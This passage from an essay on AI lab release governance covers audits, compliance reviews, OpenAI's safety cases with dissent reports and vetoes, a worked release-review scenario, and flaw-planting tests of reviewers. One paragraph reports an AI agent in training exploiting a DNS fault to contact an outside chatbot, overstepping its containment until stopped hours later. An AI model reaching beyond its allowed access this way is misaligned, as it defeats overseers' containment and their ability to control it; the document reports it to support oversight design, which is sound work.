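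Internal audit may also be too slow for a dispute about a particular launch. Even a rapid, limited audit takes six to eight weeks, and Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. Auditors could test a lab's procedures between launches, but they would struggle to settle a dispute that arises two weeks before a launch.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outside firm judge whether a company follows its own framework. It distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which would examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. A compliance review could reveal that staff had skipped a required test, and employees may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. But the reviewer could also find full compliance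 with a framework whose tests have little to do with the risk.

Whether a review affects release decisions depends largely on which version the company chooses. In the most minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, reviewers read material such as public documents and organisation charts, the company acknowledges that a review took place, and no finding delays anything. That design makes the review ritual compliance as far as release decisions are concerned, although the findings might improve later practice. In the most demanding version, reviewers also examine technical systems, and the company does not take certain actions until it complies in key areas.

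A firm hired to review a lab faces the usual temptation to please a paying client, and it is hard to find one firm with all the skills needed. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms highly on compliance work but poorly on knowledge of frontier AI, and give METR and Apollo the opposite ratings. They suggest hiring both kinds of firm, which costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

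Compliance reviews can also cause checklist drift. When a framework is vague, reviewers can tick a box whatever the lab does. For example, Anthropic's policy said the company "may" ask outside experts before its final decisions. Homewood and colleagues would replace such wording with if-then commitments that state when the lab must ask. Reviewers could check such a commitment, but a lab can also prepare for the check, as American nursing homes did. A lab that must consult an expert can choose one who always agrees, so a reviewer should also find out what the expert said and what the lab did about it.

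In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 was the best existing practice when they wrote in January 2026. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which Brundage and his co-authors want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and his co-authors did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet.

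Grades would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief test as an independent audit. They could also discourage capture if auditors had to meet independence standards at every level. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic probably puts it above level 1, but its grade would also depend on how much of the company METR examined.

A company could still seek level 2 only as a credential and do as little as possible to get it, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". It proposes an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Some of its co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of the work. Even a high grade wouldn't show whether the company acted on the auditors' findings.

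### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

Auditors often arrive after staff have made up their minds. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are meant to bring in disagreement earlier. They cover reinforcement learning runs, and the company was still putting them into practice when it published them, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

Under the guidelines, staff write a safety case before they start or continue a run. In it, they explain how they are training the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

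The dissent report is a promising way to counter checklist drift, because someone who has to argue that a run is dangerous must think about the danger. A member of an ethics board, by contrast, can approve a study without hearing anyone argue against it. The vetoes address the problem of findings that have no consequences. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when staff discover something that may invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw.

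The September breach shows why such a plan matters. According to 日本時事新聞, an AI agent in training used a fault in the lab's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. Any safety case that relied on the model being offline would have been wrong the whole time.

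The leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI and share its reasons for wanting a run to continue, so those interests could still sway their decisions. The guidelines also tie the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run to its safety case and to how they handle incidents. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it could also encourage them to write documents that protect themselves. The Nimrod safety case failed partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe, so a dissent report will help only if the dissenter thinks their own argument could succeed.

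Dissenters also have to feel safe. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that communications around their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They deny leaking to the press or exceeding their duties in dealing with outsiders. This is only their side of the dispute, and they had already left when they described how colleagues felt. If they are right, dissent reports at OpenAI may raise only minor objections.

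Anonymous interviews could help show whether they are right. Homewood and colleagues recommend such interviews for outside reviews because employees may hide problems if they fear retaliation or think speaking up won't change anything.

The staged reviews OpenAI described in November extend this scrutiny beyond training. The move to staff use is a big step because the model leaves its isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this move, staff test how the model behaves and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. Before a public release, they also review warnings raised during staff use.

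Early reviews can produce findings before anyone has promised customers a launch date. But reviewers at one stage may rely on those at the next to catch problems, as Menikoff feared would happen when forty boards read the same trial. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It is too early to tell whether the new procedures have changed decisions that the old ones would not have.

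### A release decision two weeks before launch

Imagine a lab that tests each new model on 200 hacking tasks. Under its framework, a model that scores 60% may have crossed a capability threshold and may need stronger safeguards. Two weeks before launch, a new model solves 116 tasks (58%).

In a ritual review, the safety group meets for half an hour. The lead tester reports the score, the chair confirms that it is below 60%, and the head of product asks whether anything else stands in the way. A junior engineer knows that 14 of the tasks timed out and that the test counted them as failures. Nobody asks her, and she assumes somebody senior has already thought about it.

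The lead tester updates the previous model's report, writing that the score was below the threshold and existing safeguards remain appropriate. Executives approve the release by email. The company has already announced the release date, and a score of 61% would have led to another test run, not a delay. Nobody looks at the decision again until the next model is ready. An inspector would find that the lab had completed every step in its framework.

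In a substantive review, the lab decides before testing that it will look more closely at any score between 50% and 70%, because the test isn't precise enough to settle such cases. If the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the hacking that worries the lab, a score of 58% has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the model's real success rate could easily be above 60%.

The junior engineer presents the problem with the 14 tasks and runs them again with more time. The model solves nine, which raises its score to 125 out of 200, or 62.5%. Rerunning only the failures can't lower the score, but this bias is acceptable when the purpose is to find out how much the model can do. Outside experts then spend a week testing the model on newly discovered software flaws, and it succeeds on several.

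A colleague writes two pages arguing that the model has crossed the threshold. The launch team replies that the model still needs expert help with the hardest steps. The group hears the evidence of danger before the head of product explains what a delay would cost, which is also a fair consideration. The head of safety can refuse the release, and she says she will unless the lab turns off the most advanced hacking abilities for ordinary customers. The executives agree to turn them off.

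The lab releases the restricted model on the planned date. The lab's record of the decision contains both scores, the best argument against release, the reply to it and the reason for the restriction. It also lists what would reopen the decision, such as a customer getting around the restriction. A month later, an internal auditor checks that the restriction is still in place, and outside testers try to break it. They report to the board, and the head of safety can withdraw the model if the testers succeed.

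The public would see a launch on the same day in both cases. An outsider would need the record to tell the two apart, and would have to check with the people involved that it had been kept honestly.

The substantive review has its own weaknesses. A model that scores 49% avoids the extra testing, so the lab has partly moved the problem of a cutoff from 60% to 50%. But crossing the lower cutoff only leads to extra testing, so staff have less reason to fudge the score, which fits the argument for consequences that a company can bear. The week of expert testing might also have produced no clear answer, and the head of safety would then have had to decide whether to delay.

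### Planting known flaws

A lab that doesn't know which kind of review it has could find out by planting known flaws in review files and counting how many the reviewers catch. The GAO's surgical gel plan was a test of this kind. A lab could prepare 20 realistic files with one serious flaw in each. The flaw might be that staff tested the filter on an older version of the model, or that they counted timed-out tasks as failures.

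Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of the 20 flaws. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, but because the sample is so small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 36% would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and reviewers with a true rate of 81% would catch 12 or fewer about as rarely. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent and that the 20 flaws are a fair sample of the kind the lab cares about.

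The lab could conclude that its reviewers read the files and that they miss a substantial share of serious flaws. If the lab had claimed that its reviews catch 95% of serious flaws, this result would be strong evidence against that claim. But the lab couldn't tell whether its reviewers catch more than half. It also couldn't show that a modest reform had worked, since an increase from 12 flaws caught to 15 could easily be luck.

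Using more flaws would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 60 catches out of 100, it would still run from about 50% to 70%. No lab has 100 major releases to use, so a lab would have to build up the total over several years from old or invented files.

Reviewers who objected to everything would catch all 20 flaws, so the lab should also include files without flaws and count false alarms. Outsiders should choose the flaws, because the lab may choose ones that are too easy to find. If the lab uses a live file, it must remove the planted flaw before the real decision. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual, which would make the measurement less accurate but might improve the reviews.

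People can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. A lab that had never imagined a model reaching the internet through DNS would not have tested whether its reviewers could spot that weakness. A high catch rate is therefore better evidence that reviewers will spot familiar mistakes than that they will spot new dangers.

Catching a flaw also doesn't mean anyone will act on it. In practice exercises, the lab could send the reviewers' findings to the executives who approve releases, without telling them that the flaws were planted, and record what they decide. If the executives approved ten of the twelve flawed releases unchanged and without a good reason, hiring better reviewers wouldn't help much.
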